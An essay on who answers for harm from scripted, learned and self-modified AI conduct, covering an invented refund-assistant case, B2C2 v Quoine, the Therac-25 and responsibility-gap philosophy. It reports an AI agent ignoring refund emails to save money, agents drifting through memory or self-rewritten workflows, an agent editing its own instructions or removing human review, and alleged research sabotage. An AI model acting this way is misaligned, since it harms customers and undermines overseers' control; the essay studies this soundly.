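# Who Is Responsible for AI Behaviour That Is Scripted, Learned or Self-Modified

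## Three sources of AI behaviour and the kinds of responsibility

When an AI system causes harm, the developer who built or trained it, the deployer who put it to work, or the system itself might be responsible. Which of them should answer for the harm depends partly on where the behaviour came from. Scripted conduct follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Learned conduct comes from training on data or feedback, with no one composing the particular response. Self-modified conduct results from changes that the system made to itself after release. Many working systems mix these.

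An invented case shows the differences. An online shop in Britain uses an automated assistant to decide refund requests. The shop takes back unwanted goods for 14 days after delivery and, as consumer law requires, refunds faulty goods for 30 days. A customer's kettle stops heating on day 20, and she asks for a refund. All three versions of the assistant described below wrongly refuse, each for a different reason.

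### A decision table

In the first version, a programmer has turned the shop's policy into a table of conditions and outcomes. The program checks the delivery date and the reason for the return against each row in order, and applies the first row that fits. Row one is to refuse any item delivered more than 14 days ago, and row two is to refund any faulty item. The kettle fits row one, so the program refuses the return without checking row two.

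In a scripted system, a person writes the rule in a file, and the same request gets the same answer every time. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes these older rule-based systems as more predictable than the trained models now in common use because people supply the rules. *Recital 12* of the EU's AI Act, which explains the Act's definition of AI, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A European shop that used only a scripted system would therefore fall outside the Act, though contract and consumer law would still bind it.

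Anyone who tried the case of a faulty item on day 20 could have predicted the refusal. That includes the programmer, who chose the order of the rows, and whoever at the shop approved the table. Either could have prevented it by getting two rows swapped. Predicting the outcome is harder with several hundred rows, since no one can keep all the combinations in mind, but running the case before launch would still show the result.

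### A model trained on past conversations

The shop now replaces the table with a language model, which a developer has trained on 50,000 old conversations between customers and staff. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn text into probabilities for the next word. In training, a program feeds in the start of an old conversation, compares the model's probabilities with the word the employee actually wrote, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this millions of times. Often a second stage follows, in which people or another model score whole replies and the program adjusts the weights to make the kind that scored well more likely. In most products the weights stay fixed after training, and the model uses the same weights for every customer's message.

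A model with fixed weights can give different replies to identical requests, because the software usually draws each word at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. The model's output also depends on what the customer wrote earlier in the same conversation. That is not self-modification, because nothing carries over once the conversation ends.

Suppose most late requests in the old conversations came from people who had changed their minds, and staff refused them. A model trained on those conversations learns to associate lateness with refusal, so it also refuses the kettle customer, who described the fault in a hurry. No one wrote that rule or can find it just by reading the model's weights.

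Although the developer could not have predicted this reply to this customer, it could have expected a model trained on such conversations to get some late claims for faulty goods wrong, and could have estimated roughly how many by testing the model on a few hundred invented requests. The developer also had the most direct means of prevention, since it chose the training data and could retrain the model. The shop usually cannot change the weights, but it can write instructions for the model, check samples of its decisions, and have a person review refusals before they go out.

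Written instructions may determine less of an AI's behaviour than a deployer hopes. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had several models run competing vending machines over a simulated year, each told to make more money than the others. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. This was a simulation with a blunt goal, and a real shop would presumably write better instructions. Still, payments differed by a factor of more than seventy under the same goal, and a deployer could not have predicted this from its instructions without running a test, as Andon Labs did.

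### An assistant that changes after release

In the third version, the shop runs the model as an agent, a program that works through tasks for weeks with access to the shop's systems. At the start of each session, the agent reads an instruction file that describes what it is and how it should act. It is also allowed to edit this file. After a run of dubious claims, it adds a line saying that customers who report faults after 14 days are usually dishonest and should get a refusal. The next morning, the software loads the edited file before the first customer's message. The model's weights have not changed, but the kettle customer gets a refusal.

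One product that works this way is OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model access to a person's messages, files and calendar. It comes with a template for such a file, named SOUL.md. The template contains the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell the user about any change.

The developer of the agent software could predict that the file would change, because it was designed to, but not what the new line would be. The shop was better placed to find out, since the line was in plain English, possibly for days, in a file that any manager could have opened. The shop could have prevented the refusal by locking the file or requiring approval for each edit, and the developer could have made either of those the default. The company that trained the underlying model was less directly involved and may never have heard of the shop. A self-written rule is harder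 to predict than a learned one, but once it exists it is about as easy to read as a row in the decision table.

*Recital 12* of the AI Act calls this kind of change adaptiveness after deployment, meaning self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The Law Commission uses "adaptiveness" more broadly, to include what a model learns before release. Editing an instruction file is one of four mechanisms that produce change after deployment, and they differ considerably in what a person can see and undo.

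**Further training on new data.** The system trains again on fresh conversations it has collected or practice tasks it has generated. This changes the weights, and any answer may change as a result. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. Safety scores fell in all of them, even where the practice material contained nothing explicitly harmful, and the decline was gradual in the two models tracked over 200 training steps. A refund assistant retrained every night on the day's chats would train on its own mistaken refusals as examples. The change would not appear as a new rule that anyone could read, but the shop could restore an older copy of the weights if someone had kept one.

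**Stored memory.** The agent saves notes on past cases, and the software gives the model the relevant ones when a similar case comes up. The model's weights don't change. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent with such a memory for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, this followed from a single event between rounds 50 and 60, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it linked refunds with good ratings. This error was the opposite of the one in the kettle case, but an agent rated highly for saving money could presumably drift towards refusals in the same way.

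In a companion experiment, the team wrote the memories by hand for forty cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models then chose the action that had worked before over the one that served the user. With the memory removed, none of the models gave an unsafe reply. This is good evidence that the memory caused the problem, but weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, because the researchers had built the cases around tempting shortcuts. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes explicit that memory counts as self-change only if it feeds back into behaviour, so an archive of refund chats that the software never reloads would not count.

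**Edits to an instruction file** differ from edits to memory mainly in priority. The Bau Lab's guide to the software, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, describes SOUL.md as the file that the agent reads at the start of every session, and a separate MEMORY.md as a kind of journal of things worth keeping. OpenClaw's own documentation treats SOUL.md as the layer for high-priority instructions. An agent with write access to both files can turn a memory, such as "three late claims turned out to be false", into an instruction, such as "refuse late claims", in a single edit.

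**Rewriting its own code.** Ordinary software around the model fetches orders, counts the days since delivery and decides which cases go to a human. Some agents can change this software too. The survey's example is Gödel Agent, a research system that modifies its own implementation. The refund assistant might delete the step that sends disputed refusals to a manager, because that step slows the queue. Even a rewrite that looks harmless can do damage. Shao and colleagues let an optimisation program rearrange a coding agent's workflow over 20 iterations, and the winning design produced three independent answers and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which could also be the more dangerous one.

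An update from the developer is none of these, because when a company retrains its model and ships a new version, people inside the company made the decision and can explain it. In November 2026 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reported a company spokesperson's reply that Anthropic does not degrade such answers at serving time (while the model is in use), but had limited some AI research skills when training its Fable 5.2 model. Users may dislike that policy, but they know it is Anthropic's. From the outside, though, an update and a self-edit can look identical, since either can make the assistant refuse on Tuesday what it granted on Monday. Only a record of which model version and which files were in place each day can distinguish them. Some changes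 fall in between. For example, OpenClaw's documentation offers owners a prompt that gets the agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md, so the owner starts the change and the model picks the words.

### Cause, blame and compensation

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" can mean several things. It may be a question about who caused the refusal, in the sense that it would not have happened without what they did. By that test, many people caused it, including the developer, the manager who chose the product and, in the second version, the employees whose old chats went into the training data. The assistant is also a cause, in the way that a frayed wire is a cause of a fire.

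Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, requires more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, was able to know and consider the likely consequences, and acted freely. In the kettle case, control and knowledge matter most. The programmer who put the rows in the wrong order had control and could have known, while the employees whose chats became training data had neither control nor knowledge. The manager in the third version is harder to judge because she had full control over the instruction file but never opened it, so she didn't know about the new line. Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on whether she ought to have looked. She had let a program rewrite its own instructions, which seems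 a fairly strong reason to look.

The encyclopedia also describes a problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to tell who was responsible for what. A responsibility gap is worse, because someone should be answerable for the harm but no one can fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create such gaps.

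In most of the cases that matter here, legal responsibility means owing compensation, which a person can owe without deserving any blame. The shop owes the customer the price of her kettle even if everyone involved did nothing wrong. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Conversely, a manager who reads the agent's new line and ignores it deserves some blame even if, by luck, no customer with a faulty kettle ever writes in.

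To recover the price of the kettle, the customer would rely on her contract and her consumer rights. Other legal routes matter more for injuries, for example if the assistant also told her that the kettle was safe to keep using and it then burned her.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, that she would not have been harmed otherwise, and that a reasonable person could have expected harm of this kind (foreseeability). The Law Commission notes that the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable and that even a very small risk can count. So the shop could not avoid liability merely because no one could have predicted the wording of the bad advice, though it might well do so by showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions.

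Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. Under product liability law, the kettle's manufacturer can owe her compensation for a defective kettle however carefully it ran its factory.

Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another, usually an employee at work. If a human clerk had carelessly told her the kettle was safe, the shop could have been vicariously liable. The doctrine does not fit the assistant well, because the law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can commit a wrong. A court could avoid this problem by treating the assistant's message as the shop's own.

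The UK's consumer regulator reaches much the same result by comparing AI agents to employees. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if someone else designed or supplied the agent. One of the guidance's examples is a refund agent. The regulator expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly, check that decisions respect the customer's statutory rights and the right time limits, and correct the prompts quickly if the agent keeps overlooking, for instance, an extended returns policy. Breaches of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance makes no exception for a refusal that came from training or from a file the agent edited itself. The shop is responsible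 to the customer for all three versions of the assistant, and the origin of the refusal starts to matter when the shop tries to pass the cost on to the developer.

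## Scripted conduct: a trading program in Singapore and a radiation machine

Scripted conduct ought to be the easiest kind to trace to a person, since someone wrote the rule down. Singapore's courts had to trace such conduct after two companies' programs made a sale late one night at a price no one at either company would have considered normal. The judgments are the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) and, on appeal, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

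### A sale at 250 times the market price

B2C2, an English company, was a market maker in cryptocurrencies. It offered to buy and sell the same currency more or less continuously and earned the small difference between its buying and selling prices. One of the 15 exchanges it used belonged to Quoine, a Singapore company. Quoine also did about 98% of the market making on that exchange.

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, wrote nearly all of its trading software. To price an order, the software read the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignored very small ones and calculated a price from the rest. If the order book were empty, it would have nothing to calculate from and would stop. Boonen wanted it to run unattended day and night, so he made it always add an artificial "deep price" to the list. For sales of ether, he set the deep price at 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price in April 2017 was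 about 0.04 bitcoin, so normally no one would have accepted an offer at the deep price.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders, and no warning went out because warnings were switched off. Over the next six days, the number of existing orders gradually fell.

Late on 19 April this affected two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their positions against the nearly empty order book, calculated that their collateral was too low, and began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price, however high. For one of them, Pulsar Trading Capital, it started buying at 11.31 pm at just under 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Once Quoine's old orders were gone, the software took other traders' offers at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. At 11.52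 pm B2C2's orders appeared at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, and the software accepted them because no cheaper offers were left.

In total, B2C2 sold the two customers about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the earlier price it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 because Quoine had not programmed it to check the balance first.

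The next day Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, decided that the price was far too abnormal, and Quoine reversed the trades. Under its own terms, however, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine had posted a notice on its website about cancelling trades at aberrant prices, but the courts held that the notice was never part of the contract. B2C2 sued, and Quoine's main defence was that a mistake had made the sales invalid.

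### Whose knowledge counts

A mistake does not usually release anyone from a contract, because the other side is entitled to rely on what was agreed. The doctrine of unilateral mistake makes an exception where the other side knew about the mistake or should have known. Singapore law has two versions of this exception. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known and also behaved unconscionably. In an earlier Singapore case, an online seller listed printers at the wrong price. A buyer who could see that the offer was too good to be true told his friends, and they ordered printers as well. The court held that the buyers had known of the mistake and could not enforce the sales.

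At common law, the mistake also has to be about the terms of the deal. In the standard example, an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. A seller can hold the buyer to the bargain if he knows only that the buyer has misjudged the oats, but not if he knows that the buyer thinks he has been *promised* old oats.

All this assumes that somebody was thinking about the contract when it was made. Fu points out in *Algorithmic Contracts* that traditional contract law is based on two human beings reaching an agreement. At 11.52 pm on 19 April, no one at B2C2 or Pulsar knew that a sale was taking place. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at that moment mattered, in which case the doctrine could hardly ever apply against a company trading by software. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night and to ask what they would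 have known.

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, rejected both arguments. He compared the programs to a kitchen blender. If the intention behind running a blender matters, a court considers what the cook who put in the ingredients intended. The person who switches on trading software may know nothing about how it works, so the court should instead consider the intention of the programmer who made it work that way, and what the programmer knew when writing the relevant part.

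Four of the five appeal judges agreed, and they relied heavily on the software being deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, and did only what its programmer had told it to do. A court could therefore trace the price back to the person who had set it. The majority also extended the period in which knowledge counts up to the moment of the contract. A programmer or operator who learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been unaware of it earlier. The court had to decide whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the deep price, and meant to take advantage of that.

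To answer it, Thorley, the trial judge, had to work out why Boonen had chosen a single number. Boonen had originally set the deep price close to infinity, then at about 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 he cut it to 10. Quoine's expert suspected that he did this to make a sale more likely, since an exchange might reject a more extreme price. Boonen agreed that he had wanted to avoid rejection, but said that he had also been replacing one figure for all currencies with separate figures for each, after B2C2 began trading the volatile South African rand, and that a price of 10 gave better protection against bugs and sudden market moves. The expert also noticed that the software limited how much ether it could sell, but not how much bitcoin it could receive in return. Thorley believed Boonen, found the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and accepted that Boonen had never thought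 in detail about how anyone might come to pay such a price.

The majority upheld those findings. They said Boonen could have known of the mistake only if he had foreseen a "perfect storm" of failures. They also held that the customers' only mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of the sale. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, with damages to be decided later.

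Jonathan Mance dissented. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" showed that he realised something had gone badly wrong as soon as he saw the trades. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. If that trader would have thought there had obviously been a fundamental error, a court should be able to undo the sale in equity, as long as innocent third parties did not suffer. He thought the majority's test required Boonen either to have predicted this particular failure or to have believed that every sale at the deep price must be a mistake.

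The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without reviewing each deal and could have bargained for a right to cancel. The email came after the sale, so it was not evidence of what Boonen had known beforehand. Certainty does matter when programs resell within hours. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin it received from them on nine other exchanges. Even so, Mance seems to have the stronger argument on these facts, because B2C2 had not shown that a reversal would hurt anyone. His test would be harder to apply to something without a public market price, such as custom software, where a high price might just be a bad deal.

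### When no one chose the price

Thorley said the law would have to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to "have a mind of its own", and he declined to go beyond the case in front of him. The appeal judges also stated their rule for deterministic programs, and said legislation might be more appropriate if the law ever needed a fundamental redesign.

Suppose that Boonen had instead trained a model on past trades to make as much profit as possible, and that it had learned to ask for 10 bitcoin whenever the order book was thin. Quoine's lawyers could still have asked him why the price was 10, but he would have had no reason to give, because he had never chosen it. He could have told them about the goal he set, the data he used and the tests he ran. A court might then ask whether he should have expected that kind of training to produce offers that only a mistaken buyer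 would accept. That is a sensible question, but it is about foreseeability and care, and it could not establish the actual knowledge that the common-law version of the doctrine requires. (Some philosophers go further and argue that when a machine learns, its makers lose the control that would make them responsible.)

Determinism is also not quite the right place to draw the line. A trained model with fixed weights, run without randomness, always produces the same output from the same input. Yet it meets only half of the appeal court's description, because no one programmed the particular response. Boonen's software met both halves, so the judges had no need to separate them. They could reason from the price back to the programmer because he had written it. If a court applied the rule to every deterministic program, including trained models, it would sometimes be looking for a thought the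 developer never had.

The majority's point about people who keep a program running transfers much better. A trader who notices that their model is profiting heavily from a broken exchange, and leaves it on, knows about the mistake regardless of how the model arrived at the price. For present-day AI agents that make contracts, another question is what their users authorised them to agree to.

### The Therac-25

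The Singapore courts had a fairly easy case in one respect, because the program had a single main programmer, who still ran the company, remembered his reasons and made a good witness. Scripted systems often come from much larger organisations, and the people those systems harm may never get such an explanation.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) called these the most serious computer-related accidents to date, at least among nonmilitary accidents that had been admitted.

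The machine could treat patients directly with a low-intensity electron beam or use a far more intense beam to produce X-rays. A patient would receive a huge overdose if the intense beam came on when the machine was not set up for it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Feitelson's lecture slides on the same article, attributes the overdoses to race conditions in reading what the operator typed. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first. An operator could trigger this fault by correcting an entry quickly, but might never see it when typing more slowly. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the physicist Fritz Hager could reproduce it only by working through the entries repeatedly with the operator.

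The Therac-25 radiation machine makes the Singapore judges' picture of scripted software look a little too simple. It followed its written instructions throughout, but the timing of the keystrokes was part of the input and no one was tracking it, so in the hospitals the same treatment seemed to go well on one day and terribly on another.

In 1996, when most software was still scripted, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25 and described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, later applied these barriers to machine learning. On Nissenbaum's account, people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She worried that computers would make such accountability rarer, sometimes because people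 were honestly confused about who was to blame and sometimes because they were avoiding blame.

**The problem of many hands**, familiar from the kettle case, is that too many people contribute to one outcome. Computing Cases, a teaching resource, lists the manufacturer's managers, design teams, sales staff and field engineers, the hospitals' physicists and operators, and regulators in two countries. It warns against ending the analysis once the programmer is found to have made serious mistakes. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. On the Therac-25, nearly all responsibility for safety rested on the software, yet *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the first safety analysis left the software out. These decisions helped make the programmer's error so dangerous. Leveson noted in *The Therac-25*, thirty years after the accidents, that where hardware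 backups still exist, software often controls them too.

Quoine's case also involved many people, although the legal argument focused on Boonen. Thorley listed seven things Quoine could have done to avoid liability, including updating the password, turning on the warning, blocking abnormal prices, checking customers' balances and writing a cancellation clause into its terms. These tasks would have fallen to several people, and none of the tasks depended on what Boonen knew.

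If everyone accepts that software has errors, people can start to treat an error as no one's fault. Lozada came close to saying this in court. When asked why the exchange had transferred bitcoin that Pulsar did not have, he said that it is hard to foresee everything and "that's why we have bugs in systems". He agreed under further questioning that this was an oversight in the design and not necessarily a bug. A design oversight is the fault of whoever decided what the system should do, even if the programmer carried out the design perfectly. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors at all. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as ones that overlook a possible situation.

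The excuse is partly true, since good engineering does not prevent every error. It is still fair to ask whether the manufacturer took basic precautions and made sure that any remaining error could not kill anyone. That question is harder to answer for machine learning. An engineer can compare a scripted program with its specification and find the faulty line, but a trained model usually has no specification for each response, so people may disagree about whether a bad answer is an error. Cooper and colleagues think research on robustness, which tests whether a model behaves as expected in unusual conditions, can help somewhat because researchers first have to say what they expect.

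**The computer as scapegoat.** People can shift blame onto a computer as if it were a moral agent. With the Therac-25, people at first trusted the computer too much to suspect it. When a patient at the Kennestone oncology centre in Georgia said in 1985 that the machine had burned her, the technician told her this was impossible. Later that year, a woman treated in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip and went on receiving treatment. Leveson and Turner report that no one acknowledged a malfunction there until after later accidents were understood. Trusting the computer and blaming it both draw attention away from the people who designed it. Thorley ruled out the scapegoat defence for trading software by calling the programs "mere machines", but a future defendant could use his remark about AI with a mind of its own to revive it.

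Companies keep the rights to their software while using standard terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Under Quoine's terms, customers used the exchange at their own risk and Quoine was not liable for their losses. The terms did not protect Quoine from B2C2's claim, which was over Quoine's own decision to reverse a completed trade.

Leveson and Turner observed that companies' fear of liability or lost business makes it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 accidents were never officially investigated, so only partial information exists on how the manufacturer developed its software and checked its quality. Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability requires a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Boonen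 spent days explaining to a judge why he had typed the number 10. A person also wrote the Therac-25's instructions, but the patients' families never got a comparable public account of why they were written that way.

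## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

When a machine's behaviour comes from learning, there may be no one like Boonen who can explain it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* in 2004 that for a growing share of what such machines do, it would be unjust to hold any human being responsible. His examples were lifts, toy robots and Mars vehicles, but the debate about AI still starts from his argument, which has four steps:

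1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person had enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them. With a machine, this means being able to predict what it will do.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use.
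4. Neither of them therefore has enough control, and holding either one responsible would be unjust.

The second step rests on an account of ordinary machines. The owner learns from the operating manual how the machine will respond to what she does, and this gives her control over it. She is responsible for the results as long as the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Even without a manual, everyone knows roughly how a candle behaves. If a man burns his house down with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

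Sometimes neither a machine's operator nor its programmer is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, no one is to blame, and society absorbs the loss. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to judge new ground. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no command from the technician caused the fall. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered on Mars.

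In another of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. In a third, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

In these three cases, the learning that matters happens after release. Matthias defines machine learning as a machine changing its own rules during operation, which is self-modified conduct. His one example that seems to involve a finished system is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. Its designers set it to err towards false alarms rather than missed cancers. He thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm, because the programmer did the best he could and everyone knew the program's limits. This argument rests on reasonable care and would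 apply equally to a scripted program. A language model with fixed weights is more like the cancer program than the lift, so his argument covers fewer present-day products than its reputation suggests.

### What the programmer gives up

To support the third step, Matthias goes through programming techniques in order of how much control they leave the programmer. With ordinary imperative code, the programmer writes every instruction, can inspect the program at any moment and can change any line. All errors are the programmer's. Boonen's trading software was written this way.

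The programmer of an expert system gives up control over the order of events. She writes facts and rules, for example about motor faults, and a separate program searches them for a conclusion by a route she may not know. This loss of control is small, because people can still read the rules and correct any that are wrong.

A neural network contains no such rules. The designer chooses its layout and trains it on examples, but may be unable to state the distinction it learns to make. People can find out what it has learned only by giving it test cases, as an examiner does with a student, and they can't look inside to see what is missing.

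Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, also takes away stable test results if it continues during use. Matthias describes a 90-floor tower with 16 lifts and a week-long conference on floor 34. The lifts have to learn to wait there and then unlearn it, and they do both by trial and error. The designer can't eliminate the errors because the system learns from them. (Developers now commonly apply reinforcement learning to language models before release and then fix the weights, so the technique alone does not determine how much control they lose.)

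To find a way through a maze, for example, a genetic algorithm generates many random strings of "left" and "right", discards the ones that keep hitting walls, and recombines the rest. The designer no longer composes the solution but still decides what the symbols mean. Genetic programming evolves whole programs, and the designer no longer decides even what the symbols mean. The last step is the autonomous agent, which acts where its creator cannot watch it, so the creator may hear about a fault only when it is too late to intervene.

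Matthias describes this as a "steady progression" in which the programmer becomes a creator of "software organisms". Today's agents don't fit the progression very well. The refund assistant that edits its own instruction file is an autonomous agent built on a neural network, so on his account its makers and owners should have almost no control over it. But as in the kettle case, a manager can read the new rule and delete it.

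### Weapons and the wish to punish

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He asked who would be responsible if such a weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. He argued that the manufacturer, the programmer and the commanding officer would not be, because they lack control over what the weapon does once it acts on its own. Nor would the weapon, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and its laws. But Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He called this "a minimal expression of respect" for the enemy.

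In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) objects that the usual rules of just conduct in war do not mention responsibility. They require armies to spare civilians, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means, and an army can keep or break each rule whether or not anyone is responsible. He adds that a state could show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments to the dead. The first objection seems right, but the second is weaker because a monument gives relatives no one to question about the decision that led to the deaths.

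In 2016 John Danaher, another philosopher, described a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves the punishment. The machine is not a suitable target, and although its makers may have been negligent, Danaher does not think negligence is enough for this kind of blame. He feared that people would lose trust in the law or look for a scapegoat. Königs replies that courts can still punish careless people to deter others, which may satisfy some of the same desire, and that the law should not cater to a wish for retribution anyway. Even if Königs is right about what the law should do, Danaher's worry about trust depends on how people react.

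### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" and say the two considered only one kind of responsibility, culpability. A culpability gap exists when something goes badly wrong and no one deserves blame. Their example is a crash involving an automated driving system. The driver, the car company, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data went into the system and several public agencies all played a part, and each may truthfully say that they could not have predicted or prevented the crash.

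Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain oneself to others, even when no one is accused. A doctor who relies on a deep-learning system may be unable to tell her patient why it gave a particular diagnosis, and its designers may not know either. This accountability gap can exist even if the diagnosis is correct.

Public accountability means that officials must answer to a forum of the kind Bovens described. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from caseworkers who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain the failures of their welfare systems.

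The fourth gap concerns the duty to prevent harm, which they call active responsibility. One of their examples is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their effects on people's privacy are not her concern. Another is soldiers who know the law of war but have had too little training on a new weapon to use it lawfully.

All of these gaps can arise with machines that don't learn. The Therac-25 was scripted, and it also left a gap in accountability. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), Khomkhunsorn denies that AI creates a culpability gap but accepts the gaps in accountability and active responsibility. This division is sensible because most replies to Matthias are about blame. A doctor can show that she was right to use a diagnostic system and still be unable to explain its diagnosis.

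### The decision to release

Someone decided to install a learning lift, even though no one can predict where it will be waiting next Tuesday. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, supports this reply with the case of a driver who has epilepsy. She has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk against her wish to drive, and got in. Most people would hold her responsible, as they would an army officer who armed a child soldier who then killed civilians. Both controlled the decision to start something they knew they might not be able to control later.

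Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, but called that a different point and added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. For example, if a remote region has no pathologist, an imperfect cancer program may be the best available option, and whoever supplies it controls that choice and has chosen well. The reply therefore shows that some people are responsible for taking a risk. They deserve blame only if the risk was not worth taking or they did too little to reduce it.

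The reply is strongest for conduct learned before release, because the developer can test the finished weights for months and then chooses to ship that exact model. When a system keeps changing after release, the developer can't test every later version in advance. A developer that sells an agent able to edit its own instruction file, for example, can't know what the file will later contain, but it did choose to allow the edits. The owner also decides each day to leave the agent running. More of the responsibility for conduct acquired after release therefore falls on whoever can watch the system and stop it.

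*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and names the user as the most obvious culprit, even if she is the occupant of a self-driving car. This is rather harsh on someone who may know only what the manufacturer has told her. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends assigning responsibility mainly to people who had "prerequisite control", roughly control over the conditions that made the harm possible, and who expected to benefit personally. That would usually include the company that sold the car, though the occupant also expects some benefit.

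### Foreseeing a kind of harm

When Matthias wrote that no one can predict what a learning machine will do, he could have meant the particular act or the kind of act. The particular act is often unpredictable, but the kind of act is much easier to predict. Someone who sends a self-driving car onto the road knows that it could hit a cyclist, even if they don't know whether it will. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that users ought to know this.

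Matthias dismissed this sort of prediction in another footnote. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he wrote, that doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But people can be careless even when no one could have guaranteed that nothing would go wrong. A company that knows one in a thousand of its fireworks flies sideways has to warn its customers, and perhaps change the design, even though it can't tell which one will.

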